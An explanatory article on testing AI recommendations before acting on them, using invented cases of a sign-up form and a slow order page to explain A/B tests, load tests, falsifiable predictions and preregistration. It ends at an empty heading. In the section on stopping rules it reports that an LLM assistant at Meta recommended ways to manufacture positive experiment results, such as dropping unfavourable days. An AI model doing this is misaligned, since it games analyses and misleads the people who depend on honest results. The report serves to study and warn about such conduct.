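# Testing AI Recommendations with Real Users and Load Tests Before Acting on Them

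## What an AI recommendation claims and what a test can check

An AI recommendation is a change, decision or diagnosis that an AI system proposes to a person or an organisation. The system is often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text or code in response to a prompt. Such proposals are now common in software work. Coding agents, which are LLM-based programs that edit software with little supervision, submit changes to public projects, and *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a dataset of 2.7 million of these submissions. In product work, *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that develops changes to commercial recommender systems, which select the items each user sees. It keeps, extends or discards each change after an experiment with live users.

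People who receive an AI recommendation have to decide whether to act on it, but they may lack the expertise or data to judge it by reading it. They can instead test whether its downstream implications occur. These are the consequences that people should be able to observe in users, machines or results if the recommendation is right.

### Two cases

Suppose a company's sign-up form has eight fields, and 40 of every 100 visitors who open it complete it. A product manager shows the page to an LLM and asks for improvements. The LLM recommends cutting the form to four fields. It claims that visitors give up because the form is long, and forecasts that completion will rise to 46 per cent. This case and the next are invented, including the numbers, but the advice is conventional. Scott (2024) writes in *Checkout Optimization*, for the usability research firm Baymard, that the number of fields affects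 how well an online checkout works more than the number of steps does.

In the second case, a web page that lists 100 orders with each customer's name takes two seconds to load. A developer asks an LLM to review the code. According to the review, the page is slow because the code fetches the list of orders with one database query, then loops through the orders and sends another query for each one to find the customer's name. Programmers call this the N+1 query problem. Sentry's *N+1 Queries*, part of the documentation for a monitoring product, gives a smaller example in which a page that shows ten books and their authors makes 11 queries. The usual fix is a single query that joins the two tables. The AI review proposes this fix for the order page and predicts that the page will then load in one second.

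### Diagnosis, remedy and forecast

Each of these recommendations contains a diagnosis (what is wrong, and why), a remedy (what to change) and a forecast (what will happen after the change).

| | Sign-up form | Order page |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Visitors give up because the form is long | The page is slow because it queries the database once per order |
| Remedy | Cut eight fields to four | Fetch orders and customers in one query |
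| Forecast | Completion rises from 40% to 46% | Loading time falls from 2 seconds to 1 |

People who run website experiments were splitting their hypotheses this way before LLMs existed. MarketingExperiments' *A/B Testing* lists a presumed problem, a proposed solution and an anticipated result. Optimizely, which sells experimentation software, uses nearly the same division in *Design an effective hypothesis*. The division is useful for AI recommendations because any one of the parts can be wrong while the others are right.

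The recommendation to shorten the form can be wrong in three ways. The diagnosis is wrong if visitors leave for another reason, such as distrust of the company or a submit button that does not work on their phones. The diagnosis may be right but the remedy wrong, since a field can serve a purpose that the page does not show. O'Reilly's *Less Is More* recounts how a charity had put "phone number" and "title" on its donation form in the hope of using them later. If the company sells to other businesses, its sales staff may use the extra fields to tell serious enquiries from idle ones. Conversion Rate Experts' *Win Report*, the consultancy's account of one client, describes the dilemma that a shorter form risks poorer leads. Even if the diagnosis and remedy are both right, the forecast may be wrong, with completion rising by one point instead of the six the LLM predicted.

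A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. Suppose one of the four deleted fields rejected foreign phone numbers, and this fault alone had been driving people away. Completion rises as forecast, and the company concludes that short forms work better. It then trims its other forms, but their completion rates don't change.

The order page shows how a diagnosis can be partly true. Phabricator's *Performance*, a guide for developers of a code-collaboration tool, estimates that 100 queries sent one after another take at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, or 1 to 2 milliseconds each. At 2 milliseconds, the page's 101 queries take about 0.2 seconds. The loop exists and the fix removes it, but the other 1.8 of the page's 2 seconds come from somewhere else. With identical code, each query could instead take 10 milliseconds because the database had to search a large table without an index. The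 loop would then account for a full second, and the forecast would be about right.

The fix can also introduce errors. For example, a carelessly written join drops every order without a customer record, and the page then loads quickly but with those orders missing.

### What reading can check

A careful reader can tell whether a recommendation's remedy addresses its diagnosis and whether the arithmetic is right. In the code case, the reader can also confirm that the loop exists. But the forecast depends on facts about users, traffic and hardware that the text does not contain. Often the LLM had no access to them either, because it received only a prompt and a page or some code. A good argument does not replace these facts, since advice can persuade people and still be wrong.

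Databases show most clearly how much those facts matter. In *Many Small Queries Are Efficient In SQLite*, Willison (2017) explains that SQLite runs inside the application, so queries don't cross a network, and 200 of them are just 200 fast function calls if they use indexes or small tables. Applications usually reach MySQL and PostgreSQL over a network, so developers using those databases need to avoid running many small queries. The slowdown also varies among database servers. *DBTuneSuite* (2026) reports timings for loops inside stored procedures, which are programs that run within the database. At 100,000 rows, looping slowed MySQL by 19 per cent and PostgreSQL by a factor of five, but hardly affected MariaDB. *Querying Graph-Relational Data* (2025) notes that the N+1 problem often goes unnoticed until a system holds a lot of data, so a developer who tries the order page on a laptop with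 a dozen sample orders may see no delay.

For this reason, the Django web framework's guide *Database access optimization* tells developers to profile first, measuring where the program spends its time, and to profile again after every change. It adds that its own tips may not apply to a given application, or "might even be reversed". *SWE-Opt* (2026) makes a similar point about software in general, that a different input size, data distribution or machine can move the bottleneck and undo an optimisation that used to work.

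LLMs have difficulty inferring the missing facts from the code alone. *KernelBenchX* (2026) deals with code for graphics processors, where speed depends on details such as whether a block of data fits in the chip's shared memory. None of the methods it covers takes hardware information as an explicit input, so the generated code suits a typical processor but slows down unpredictably on others. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) concludes that developers must benchmark an LLM's proposed optimisation before adopting it, though it also describes systems that pair LLMs with profiling tools as promising.

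An AI system that can run a profiler can measure how long a query takes instead of guessing, and one that can read a site's usage records may find the form field where visitors leave. But those records don't show how the company's visitors would behave with a four-field form they have never seen, so the forecast is an extrapolation until someone tests it.

### The kinds of test

An A/B test randomly assigns real users to the current version of a product (the control) or the changed one (the treatment) and compares their outcomes. Random assignment balances everything else that might affect the result, so, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains, only the change or random noise can explain a difference. The average difference the change causes is the treatment effect.

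Before the test starts, the experimenter picks a primary metric, which decides whether the change succeeded, and one or more guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the primary metric improves. In practice, a guardrail usually has some tolerance for worsening. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes an experiment that aims to increase the minutes of music people play and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case music grows at the expense of podcasts. For the sign-up form, the primary metric could be completion, and a guardrail could be the share of sign-ups that the sales staff can use. Completion is itself a surrogate, a quicker or cheaper measure used in place of the outcome that matters. The company presumably wants paying customers, who may take months to appear.

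A trial of AI advice tests the recommendation together with the person who receives it. Researchers randomly assign people or cases to decisions with or without AI advice, then compare the decisions and, where possible, their results. Researchers cannot always observe the results. For example, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) discusses judges who choose between releasing an arrestee and imposing cash bail. When a judge imposes bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released without conditions.

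A simulated user is an LLM prompted to respond as a described person would. A company could have several hundred of them fill in both versions of the form in an afternoon. This is one kind of offline evaluation, which means scoring a change on stored tasks or with an AI judge, without exposing users to it. The result is another prediction, which someone has to calibrate by comparing earlier predictions with what real users did and correcting the new ones accordingly.

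A load test sends a system a controlled workload, which is a particular mix, volume and timing of requests, to see how it behaves under demand. If fifty people open the order page at the same moment, the old code sends the database 5,050 queries and the new code sends 50, so a fix that hardly matters to one visitor may matter a great deal at peak times. Testers therefore look at both the average response time and the tail latency, which is the response time that only the slowest few per cent of requests exceed. Microsoft's *Load Testing* warns that the test environment has to resemble the real one closely and that the result is only as good as the tester's prediction of the load.

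Re-measurement means running the old and new code repeatedly on the same workload under the same conditions and comparing the times. Ordinary software tests cannot replace it because they check that a program still gives correct answers. Qi and colleagues note that a passing test cannot show that a performance fix brought any benefit.

A staged release exposes a change to a small share of users or servers first and widens only if measurements stay acceptable. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version makes 20 per cent of requests fail. If operators send it 5 per cent of traffic, the failures come to 1 per cent of all requests. Operators need to compare the new version with the old one over the same period, because Monday traffic differs from Sunday traffic regardless of the code.

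### Realism, cost and exposure to harm

The table runs roughly from the least realistic test to the most realistic.

| Test | Realism | Cost | Who suffers if the change is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Low: model output stands in for people | Low | Nobody |
| Re-measurement | Real code on a chosen workload | Low | Nobody |
| Load test | Real system or a copy, with artificial requests | Moderate: needs a faithful environment | Nobody, if the test is isolated from live services |
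| Trial of advice | Real people, with invented or live decisions | High | Participants and those they decide about, if decisions are live |
| Staged release | Real users and traffic, in a small share | Low once the machinery exists | A small share of users |
| A/B test | Real users, with a measured effect on the chosen outcome | Moderate to high: needs enough users and time | Everyone who gets the changed version |

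More realistic tests tend to cost more and put more people at risk, but cost and risk don't always rise in proportion to realism. A staged release uses the same live traffic as an A/B test but finishes sooner. According to the software-engineering article *Canary Release*, it takes minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to gather enough data. A staged release is quicker because it mainly checks whether anything breaks, so a form that works perfectly but persuades nobody would pass.

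Artificial tests can create conditions that live traffic has not yet produced, such as next year's peak. But they are not always harmless. Google warns that artificial load on a billing system could lead card providers to charge real customers.

### Predicted and observed outcomes

The predicted outcome is the value a stated measure should have if the recommendation is right. The observed outcome is the value the test records for the same measure. The gap is the observed outcome minus the predicted one. Many recommendations contain no number, so someone has to derive a predicted value before the gap can be calculated.

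A test should measure the effect of the change wherever a comparison group exists. The LLM's forecast of a 46 per cent completion rate combines a starting rate of 40 per cent with an increase of six percentage points. If an advertising campaign brings in keener visitors during the test, 45 per cent might complete the old form and 47 per cent the new one. The forecast rate would then be only one point too low, but the new form would have raised completion by two points, a third of the increase the LLM predicted.

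That is an error of size, because the change helped, but by less than forecast. In an error of direction, the outcome moves the opposite way from the forecast, for example if completion falls by one point. The gap between forecast and result is not enough to tell which error occurred. A forecast of plus ten points misses by six if the result is plus four, but the change still helped. If the forecast is plus one and the result is minus one, the gap is only two points, but anyone who acted on the forecast did harm.

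A recommendation can also be right about the direction of the primary metric and wrong about a guardrail metric, as when more visitors sign up but fewer of them are worth a call from the sales staff. A test may also leave the direction uncertain. If the company observes a two-point increase with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from minus one to plus five, the result counts against the six-point forecast but doesn't establish that the shorter form helps.

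An error in the predicted size of an improvement matters most when the change has a serious drawback. Losing four pieces of information about each customer might be worth it for six extra sign-ups per 100 visitors, but not for one. The fix to the order page has only a small drawback, so a developer who re-measures and finds a saving of 0.2 seconds instead of a full second would probably keep it. But a saving that small means the loop was not the main cause of the delay, and the developer has to go back to the diagnosis.

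## Turning a recommendation into predictions that can fail

A forecast alone gives a person little to test, because it can fail although the diagnosis is right, or come true although the diagnosis is wrong. The person therefore has to work out further consequences of the claim, including some that should be visible before anyone changes the product. This takes six steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the cause, the change and the expected effect.
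2. List the assumptions that must hold for the effect to follow.
3. Derive what people should observe if the claim is right, both before and after the change.
4. Find a rival explanation of the same problem, and derive what people should observe if that is right instead.
5. For each prediction, fix the metric, the direction and size of the effect, the population or workload, the time window, and the result that would count against the claim.
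6. Write all of this down before testing.

A test may be unable to fail if it has no rival explanation, which is easy to leave out. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a good test "severe". The London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) summarises her minimal requirement: a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people did little or nothing that would have refuted it.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, measured what happens when tests don't follow from the claim. In their system, Popper, one LLM-based agent derives a measurable implication from a hypothesis, such as "gene A regulates trait B", and another agent tests it on existing data. For each test, the first agent must state what the data should look like if the implication is true and if it is false. The method depends on the implication being false whenever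 the main hypothesis is false. Otherwise, a test can confirm a false hypothesis. A separate LLM check discards tests that break this condition.

To count false confirmations, the researchers shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. On one set of gene hypotheses, Popper then confirmed 8 per cent of the false hypotheses with the check and 34 per cent without it, against a target of 10 per cent. On a broader set, removing the check raised the rate only from 10 to 13 per cent. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rates may differ with newer, more capable models, but the condition follows from logic and applies to any model or person.

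The prediction "the page will be faster" is too vague, because a saving of one millisecond would confirm it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes that coding agents submitted to open-source projects with 1,130 from human developers. More than 80 per cent of the changes in each group came with some evidence that they worked, but only about half of those reported a performance figure. The agents used benchmarks less often than people did (46.1 against 57.2 per cent) and relied more often on reasoning about the code, though the gap in benchmark use had closed by the end of the study period.

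### The code case

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a page lists the 50 items in a customer's order and takes 140 ms to respond. The code looks up each item's stock level with a separate query (the N+1 problem). An LLM reviews the code and estimates that each lookup takes 2 ms, so the 50 lookups account for 100 of the 140 ms. It recommends replacing them with one query that fetches all 50 stock levels, which it estimates will take 6 ms.

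The claim depends on four assumptions. The lookups must run one after another, since they would take only about 10 ms in total if the code sent ten at a time. Each lookup must take about 2 ms. The remaining 40 ms must stay the same after the change, and the new page must show the same information as the old one.

If all this holds, four things follow:

- A trace, which records each step of a request and how long it took, should contain about 50 item queries.
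- The response time should rise by 2 ms for each item in the order. A page with ten items should take 60 ms, and one with 100 items should take 240 ms.
- After the fix, the 50-item page should take 40 + 6 = 46 ms.
- A page with one item should gain almost nothing, because it sends one lookup either way and takes about 42 ms.

Now suppose the lookups are fast and the formatting is slow. Each lookup takes 0.1 ms, but the code spends 1.9 ms preparing each item for display, perhaps because it reloads a list of currencies every time it prints a price. The page still takes 140 ms. The table compares what the developer would observe in each case and also gives the total duration of the lookups.

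| Observation | If the lookups are slow | If the formatting is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Item queries in the trace before the fix | About 50 | About 50 |
| Rise in response time per item before the fix | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| One-item page after the fix | About 42 ms, as before | About 42 ms, as before |
| Total duration of the item queries before the fix | 100 ms | 5 ms |
| 50-item page after the fix | 46 ms | About 140 ms |

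A developer who counts 50 queries in the trace has confirmed that the loop exists, but not that the LLM was right about the delay. The count would be the same if formatting caused the delay, so the check in Popper should discard this test. Looking for a rival explanation also led to a better test, which is to look at how long the queries took. Their duration shows which of the two caused the delay, and the developer can read it from the same trace before changing any code.

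Slow formatting shares some predictions with other causes, but testing those predictions can still rule out causes that don't share them. If a login check added 100 ms to every request, the response time would not grow with the size of the order, and a one-item page would take about 140 ms.

### How much faster the page can get

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the largest speed-up that a fix to one part can bring to the whole. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

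overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The lookups take 100 of the page's 140 ms, so *p* is about 0.71. Batching cuts them from 100 ms to 6 ms, so *s* is about 17. The page's total time falls from 140 to 46 ms, a speed-up of about 3.0. Even if the batched query took no time, the other 40 ms would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 140/40, or 3.5.

This ceiling lets a developer reject some forecasts without running anything. If the LLM had predicted a page five times faster, that forecast would have contradicted the LLM's own figures. A measured speedup above the ceiling also shows that something other than the lookups changed. If the page responds in 25 ms after the fix, for example, the new code may leave out some items, or a cache may have served a stored copy of the page.

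The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, which comes from the diagnosis. If formatting is the real cause, the lookups take 5 of the 140 ms, and no change to them can make the page more than 1.04 times faster. The law as used here also describes one request at a time, so it omits the time requests spend waiting for each other under heavy traffic.

The developer can now write a prediction that can fail. The median response time over 200 requests for 50-item orders should fall from 140 ms to between 40 and 55 ms. Both versions should run on the same afternoon, on a test server with a copy of the live database. A median above 55 ms counts against the prediction. If the median stays above 120 ms even though the trace now contains only one item query, the diagnosis was wrong.

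### Correct fixes to the wrong part

Coding agents often fix a real inefficiency that isn't the main cause of the delay. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, slowed down seven open-source applications and asked agents to restore their speed. Each application consisted of microservices, separate programs that communicate over a network. Of 1,755 runs, 982 scored zero, and in 48.7 per cent of those the agent's code worked and obeyed the rules but made the application no faster.

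In one of these runs, an agent sensibly merged seven network calls into one. It also examined the code that caused most of the slowdown, a lock that made requests queue up for five cache reads. The agent left the lock in place because each read was fast, but requests still waited a long time for the lock, and the average response took almost six seconds. Each read would have been fast whether or not the lock was the problem, so checking that could not rule the lock out. Timing one request alone and then many at once would probably have exposed the delay.

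On a hotel-booking application, an agent without profiling tools failed in two of three runs because it blamed too many network calls. With a profiling tool, it compared two routes through the system under load and found that the one through a shared database took 22.2 seconds, while the other took 10.8 ms. The agent fixed both problems and recovered 88.8 per cent of the lost speed. An agent can also misread measurements, but the tool raised this agent's average score across all the tasks from 39.4 to 47.7 out of 100. Scores fell on two of the seven applications, and Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with and without the tool only once.

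### The form case

The claim about the sign-up form needs more careful wording, because a developer can look up how long a query took but not why a visitor left a form. Suppose the product manager asks the LLM for a forecast it can defend, and it lowers its predicted completion rate from 46 to 44 per cent. The claim is now that visitors leave because the form asks for too much, so cutting it from eight fields to four will raise completion from 40 to 44 per cent. This assumes that the deleted fields are what puts people off, that the remaining fields work as before, and that the company won't need the missing information later.

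If the claim is right, the gain should come from visitors who used to leave at the deleted fields. Suppose that of every 100 visitors who open the original form, 40 complete it, 10 leave at one of the four fields to be deleted, and 50 leave elsewhere. If four of those 10 finish the short form, as forecast, the other six will leave at other points, where departures should rise from 50 to 56. If departures there fall instead, part of the gain has another source, such as a cleaner layout or a page that loads faster.

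The 10 visitors also limit completion to roughly 50 per cent at most, the rate if all of them finished. If the records showed that only two visitors in 100 left at the deleted fields, a four-point gain would need some other explanation.

One such explanation is that the sight of eight fields drives people away. The extra sign-ups would then come from visitors who now leave before typing anything. The manager should ask the LLM whether its recommendation assumes this or assumes that particular questions put people off, because the answer affects the remedy. Spreading the eight fields over two pages would make the form look shorter, but people would still have to answer every question.

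Another explanation is that the phone number field, one of the four to be deleted, rejects foreign numbers. If so, the gain should appear only among visitors with foreign numbers. If the form's length is the cause, other visitors should complete it more often too.

The short form could also attract people who don't really want an account. Suppose that, of every 100 visitors who open the current form, 40 sign up, 36 confirm their email address, and 20 still use the account after 30 days. The LLM's recommendation implies that neither of the last two numbers will fall. The manager should count both per 100 visitors, not as a share of sign-ups. If 44 people sign up with the short form and 37 confirm their address, the share who confirm drops from 90 to 84 per cent, even though the company gains one more verified account per 100 visitors.

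Predicting only that verified accounts will not fall is a weak test, however. If completion rises to 44 per cent and verified accounts stay at 36, the guardrail holds but the four extra sign-ups are worth nothing to the company. A manager who wants more customers should also predict a rise in verified accounts.

The written version could say that the site will show each form to a random half of new visitors for two full weeks, with enough visitors to distinguish a four-point rise from chance. The forecast has failed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely below four points, and the short form has done harm if the whole interval is below zero. The figures on active accounts will not be complete until about six weeks after the start, because the last people to sign up must be tracked for 30 days.

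### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose the order page still takes 138 ms after the fix. The LLM's diagnosis may be wrong, but it's also possible that the new code didn't replace the old queries, the test server is still running the previous version, or a backup slowed the database that afternoon.

A claim leads to a prediction only in combination with other assumptions. When the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't reveal which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and discovered Neptune. When Mercury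 also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and this time the error was in Newton's theory.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objects that people make too much of this, because logic may permit any excuse for a failed prediction without making every excuse reasonable. A defender of Quine can reply that standards of reasonableness are also open to revision. This dispute seldom matters in software, since a developer who blames a busy server can check the server's records, and colleagues will agree on what the records mean.

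This suggests testing the assumptions separately. *A falsificationist treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* argues that researchers can still learn from an ambiguous failed prediction if they can validate their assumptions independently, but that this is harder in the social sciences, where measurements are noisy and concepts vague. Similarly, the assumptions are easier to validate for the order page than for the sign-up form.

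For the page, the developer can test the diagnosis without the remedy. On the test server, the code can take its stock levels from a list in memory instead of the database. Nobody would release this version, but if the lookups cause the delay, the page should respond in about 40 ms. The developer can then test the remedy by checking that the new code sends one item query, that this query takes about 6 ms, and that the page shows the same items as before. Combining the two tests narrows down the fault:

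| Page without any lookups | Page with the batched query | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | The diagnosis and the remedy are both right |
| Fast | Slow | The lookups cause the delay, but the new query doesn't remove it |
| Slow | Slow | The main cause is elsewhere |
| Slow | Fast | The fix changed something besides the lookups |

For the form, the company can run three versions at once: the current one, the four-field one, and one that keeps all eight fields but accepts foreign phone numbers. If the repaired long form also reaches 44 per cent, the faulty field explains the gain and the company can keep its questions. If it stays at 40 per cent while the short form reaches 44, the phone field did not cause the difference.

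Separate tests reduce the problem but don't remove it, because each has assumptions of its own. For example, reading stock levels from memory might also avoid some of the work of converting the database's answers. Mayo has proposed testing for particular sources of error one by one as a general solution. Wheeler (2000) replies in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem* that no one has a well-developed solution.

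A successful prediction also leaves some doubt about the theory behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that a hypothesis that explains all the known facts may have many equally possible rivals that nobody has thought of. For example, the page might drop to 46 ms partly because the batched query returns less data per item, leaving less to format. This hardly matters if the developer only wants a faster page, but it does if they plan to rewrite 30 other pages on the same theory.

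### Writing the predictions down first

Writing down assumptions and metrics before a test makes it easier to notice when someone explains away a disappointing result by blaming an assumption or choosing a different metric that improved. Researchers call this preregistration, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* defines as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before collecting data. The paper argues that experiments on AI agents especially need it, because running another configuration takes so little effort that people can try many and hardly notice they are searching.

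Benchmarks that take a minute to run and dashboards with dozens of metrics make it easy to find an apparent effect by chance. If a change has no effect on any of 20 independent metrics, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to move. A manager who chooses the metric after seeing the results will usually find one that seems to have moved.

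*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM (2026)* offers a template for studies that use LLMs. Researchers state the expected effect, its direction if relevant, what will count as the effect, and the sample size. They also commit to repeating the study on a model that does not exist yet, chosen by a rule set in advance, so they cannot have tried it beforehand. A product team can do something similar by naming the next two weeks of visitors as its test population. The team seldom needs a public registry, since a dated entry in its work tracker is enough if nobody can edit it unnoticed.

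Detailed predictions are not always worth the effort. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that AI developers predict the results of safety tests before running them, to check whether they understand their models. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are barely better than chance probably doesn't understand the model. But Chan concedes that running a wider range of tests without predictions might be a simpler way to gain confidence. Likewise, a metric and a threshold may be enough for a code change that takes ten minutes to measure and one command to undo.

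### Who should write the predictions

The LLM that made the recommendation is the obvious one to write the predictions. Even a person who can't follow the code can take a minute to ask it for a number, a rival explanation and a result that would make it withdraw the advice. People can then check the answer against what happens. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists (2026)* describes a system that applies this idea to scientific research. Its LLM agents record each hypothesis with an estimated probability that it is true, then mark it as supported, refuted or dormant as results come in, and a log keeps every revision. A company that kept such a record for product and code changes could see how often its LLM's confident forecasts came true.

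LLMs can be good at deriving tests from a claim. When Huang and colleagues gave nine computational biologists the same gene hypotheses as the LLM system Popper, the system detected true hypotheses and avoided false ones about as well as the biologists, and worked almost ten times faster. With only nine people, the comparison could have missed a real difference. The LLM that checked Popper's tests was somewhat lenient. It accepted 85 per cent of a sample of proposed tests as following strongly from their hypotheses, while human raters accepted 77 per cent.

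Popper was testing hypotheses that came from elsewhere, but a model that writes tests for its own work may repeat the mistakes it made there. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five LLMs. They collected programs in which an LLM had made an error, leaving out the most obvious errors, and asked the same LLM for tests. The tests caught about 14 per cent of the errors when the LLM wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty program, and 25 per cent when it saw only the task description in a fresh conversation. Other prompts that showed the LLM the faulty code also did worse than the description alone, even when the LLM was told to reason step by step or to check its own tests.

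Both sets of tests ran at least 95 per cent of the lines of code on average, so the difference probably lay in the tests' expected results. An LLM that has seen a faulty program tends to treat what the program does as what it should do. Starting a fresh conversation avoids this with almost no extra effort, although three-quarters of the errors still went undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs (2026)* likewise reports that expected results catch more faults when an LLM derives them from a written specification, but people still need to check them.

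Tests can still have blind spots when a different author writes them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that LLM-written tests focus on the errors LLMs typically make and miss more of the faults in human-written code. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests from four LLMs and found that they concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error conditions. Tests by human developers have the same bias.

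These studies concern whether code gives correct answers, and the problem may be less severe for predictions about speed or customers. But it could still arise on the order page. An LLM that has just written the batched query might propose to test that the page now sends one item query and still displays 50 items. The new code would pass even if formatting caused the delay and orders with a discontinued item were now missing a line. Someone who had seen only the complaint about the slow page would be more likely to ask how long the page now takes to load and whether every order still looks right.

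Three parties can therefore divide the work. The LLM that gives the advice states a forecast and the assumptions behind it. A colleague, or an LLM in a fresh conversation, receives the problem without the solution and lists what a good fix would have to achieve and what else could be causing the problem. The person who will bear the consequences should decide which result is bad enough to drop the change, because that depends on what they would lose by making it. A manager whose sales staff rely on the four deleted fields may want at least three extra sign-ups per 100 visitors before giving them up, regardless of the LLM's threshold for success.

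## A/B tests of AI proposals with real users

To test the forecast that the four-field form will raise completion from 40 to 44 per cent, the site randomly assigns each new visitor one of the two forms and shows the same form on return visits. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from the new form or from chance.

Two groups that saw the same form would still complete it at slightly different rates by chance. With *n* visitors in each group and a completion rate of *p*, the standard error of the difference, the typical size of these fluctuations, is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 2,400 visitors per group and a rate of 40 per cent, that is 1.4 percentage points. Experimenters usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 2.8 points. If the forms were equally good, a difference that large would occur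 in 5 per cent of tests, half of them in favour of the new form.

Guardrail metrics also fluctuate. Suppose 36 of every 100 visitors confirm their email address, whichever form they see. With 2,400 visitors per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 2.7 percentage points either side of the estimated difference. A test could therefore find "no significant fall" in confirmed accounts despite a real loss of two per 100 visitors. The manager has to decide beforehand how large a loss the test must rule out.

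### How many users a test needs

The power of a test is the probability of a significant result when the change has an effect of a given size. Experimenters commonly aim for 80 per cent, and Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive how many users this takes. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, only half of all tests would pass the threshold, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For 80 per cent of tests to pass, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives, after slight rounding,

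*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² users per group

For the form, 16*p*(1 − *p*) is 16 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 3.84. Detecting a gain of four percentage points therefore takes 3.84/0.04² = 2,400 users per group. The table also covers other gains, on the assumption that 2,400 people open the form each week.

| True gain | Users per group | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (the LLM's first forecast) | 1,067 | 1 week |
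| 4 points (its revised forecast) | 2,400 | 2 weeks |
| 3 points (the least the manager would accept) | 4,267 | 4 weeks |
| 1 point | 38,400 | 32 weeks |

An inflated forecast leads to a test that is too small to find the real effect. If the manager sizes the test for a four-point gain and the short form really adds one point, the test has only about a one in ten chance of showing a significant gain. The manager will probably conclude that the form does nothing. If the test does show a significant gain, the estimate will be at least 2.8 points, nearly three times the true gain.

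For this reason, the manager should plan the test around the smallest gain that would justify the change, and check past results to see whether such a gain is plausible. Practitioners usually express gains as a lift, the change relative to the starting rate, so going from 40 to 44 per cent is a lift of 10 per cent. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) draw on tens of thousands of A/B tests and report that lifts are typically under 1 per cent and rarely over 2 or 3 per cent. By that standard, even raising the form's rate from 40 to 41 per cent, a lift of 2.5 per cent, would be a good result.

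Asking colleagues for a second forecast helps only a little. In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, over 100 professionals made 1,391 guesses about 13 finished tests. They got the direction right about 64 per cent of the time, and the typical guess missed by 2.7 percentage points, which was more than most of the real effects. For changes that did harm, the typical guess was 3.5 points too high. Ten of the 13 real effects were gains, so always predicting a gain would probably have been right about direction more often.

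A company with too few visitors can make its A/B tests somewhat more precise without recruiting more. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to predict each user's outcome, then adjust the comparison for those predictions. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, so with a correlation of 0.3 the test needs about 9 per cent fewer users. Poor predictions do no harm because the adjustment gives them almost no weight. The method produced modest savings in their three applications. Replacing the visitors with simulated users would save far more time, but according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), such a test gives correct results only by assumption.

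### When to stop, and whether the groups match

The formula assumes that the company analyses the results once, at the planned end. If it instead checks after each of ten equal batches of visitors and stops as soon as the difference is significant, it will declare an effect in about 19 per cent of tests, rather than 5 per cent, when the forms are equally good. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, but the company must choose such a test before it starts.

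AI assistants can lead people to break these rules. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM-based assistant that helps staff at Meta analyse experiments. In some sessions it recommended ways to manufacture a positive result, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some experimenters asked for this kind of help, for example by asking whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. The assistant can finish such a search in seconds instead of the hours an analyst once needed. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of manipulation. A manager runs a similar risk by letting the LLM that proposed the short form also interpret the results.

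Before looking at the outcome, the company should check that the two groups have roughly the planned sizes. Suppose it planned an even split but recorded 2,500 visitors with the old form and 2,300 with the new one. Chance would produce an imbalance that large in only about four of every 1,000 tests. Perhaps the new page crashes on older phones before it records the visit. The new form's completion rate would then leave out the people who couldn't use it.

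A sample ratio mismatch, in which the split of users between groups differs from the planned one, usually means that experimenters cannot trust the result. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi and colleagues describe a test by the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, of a donation box with round corners instead of square ones. The estimated effect was minus 15 per cent, and the staff found this implausible. A statistician noticed that a bug had made the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50 and 100 per cent.

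### What a positive result means

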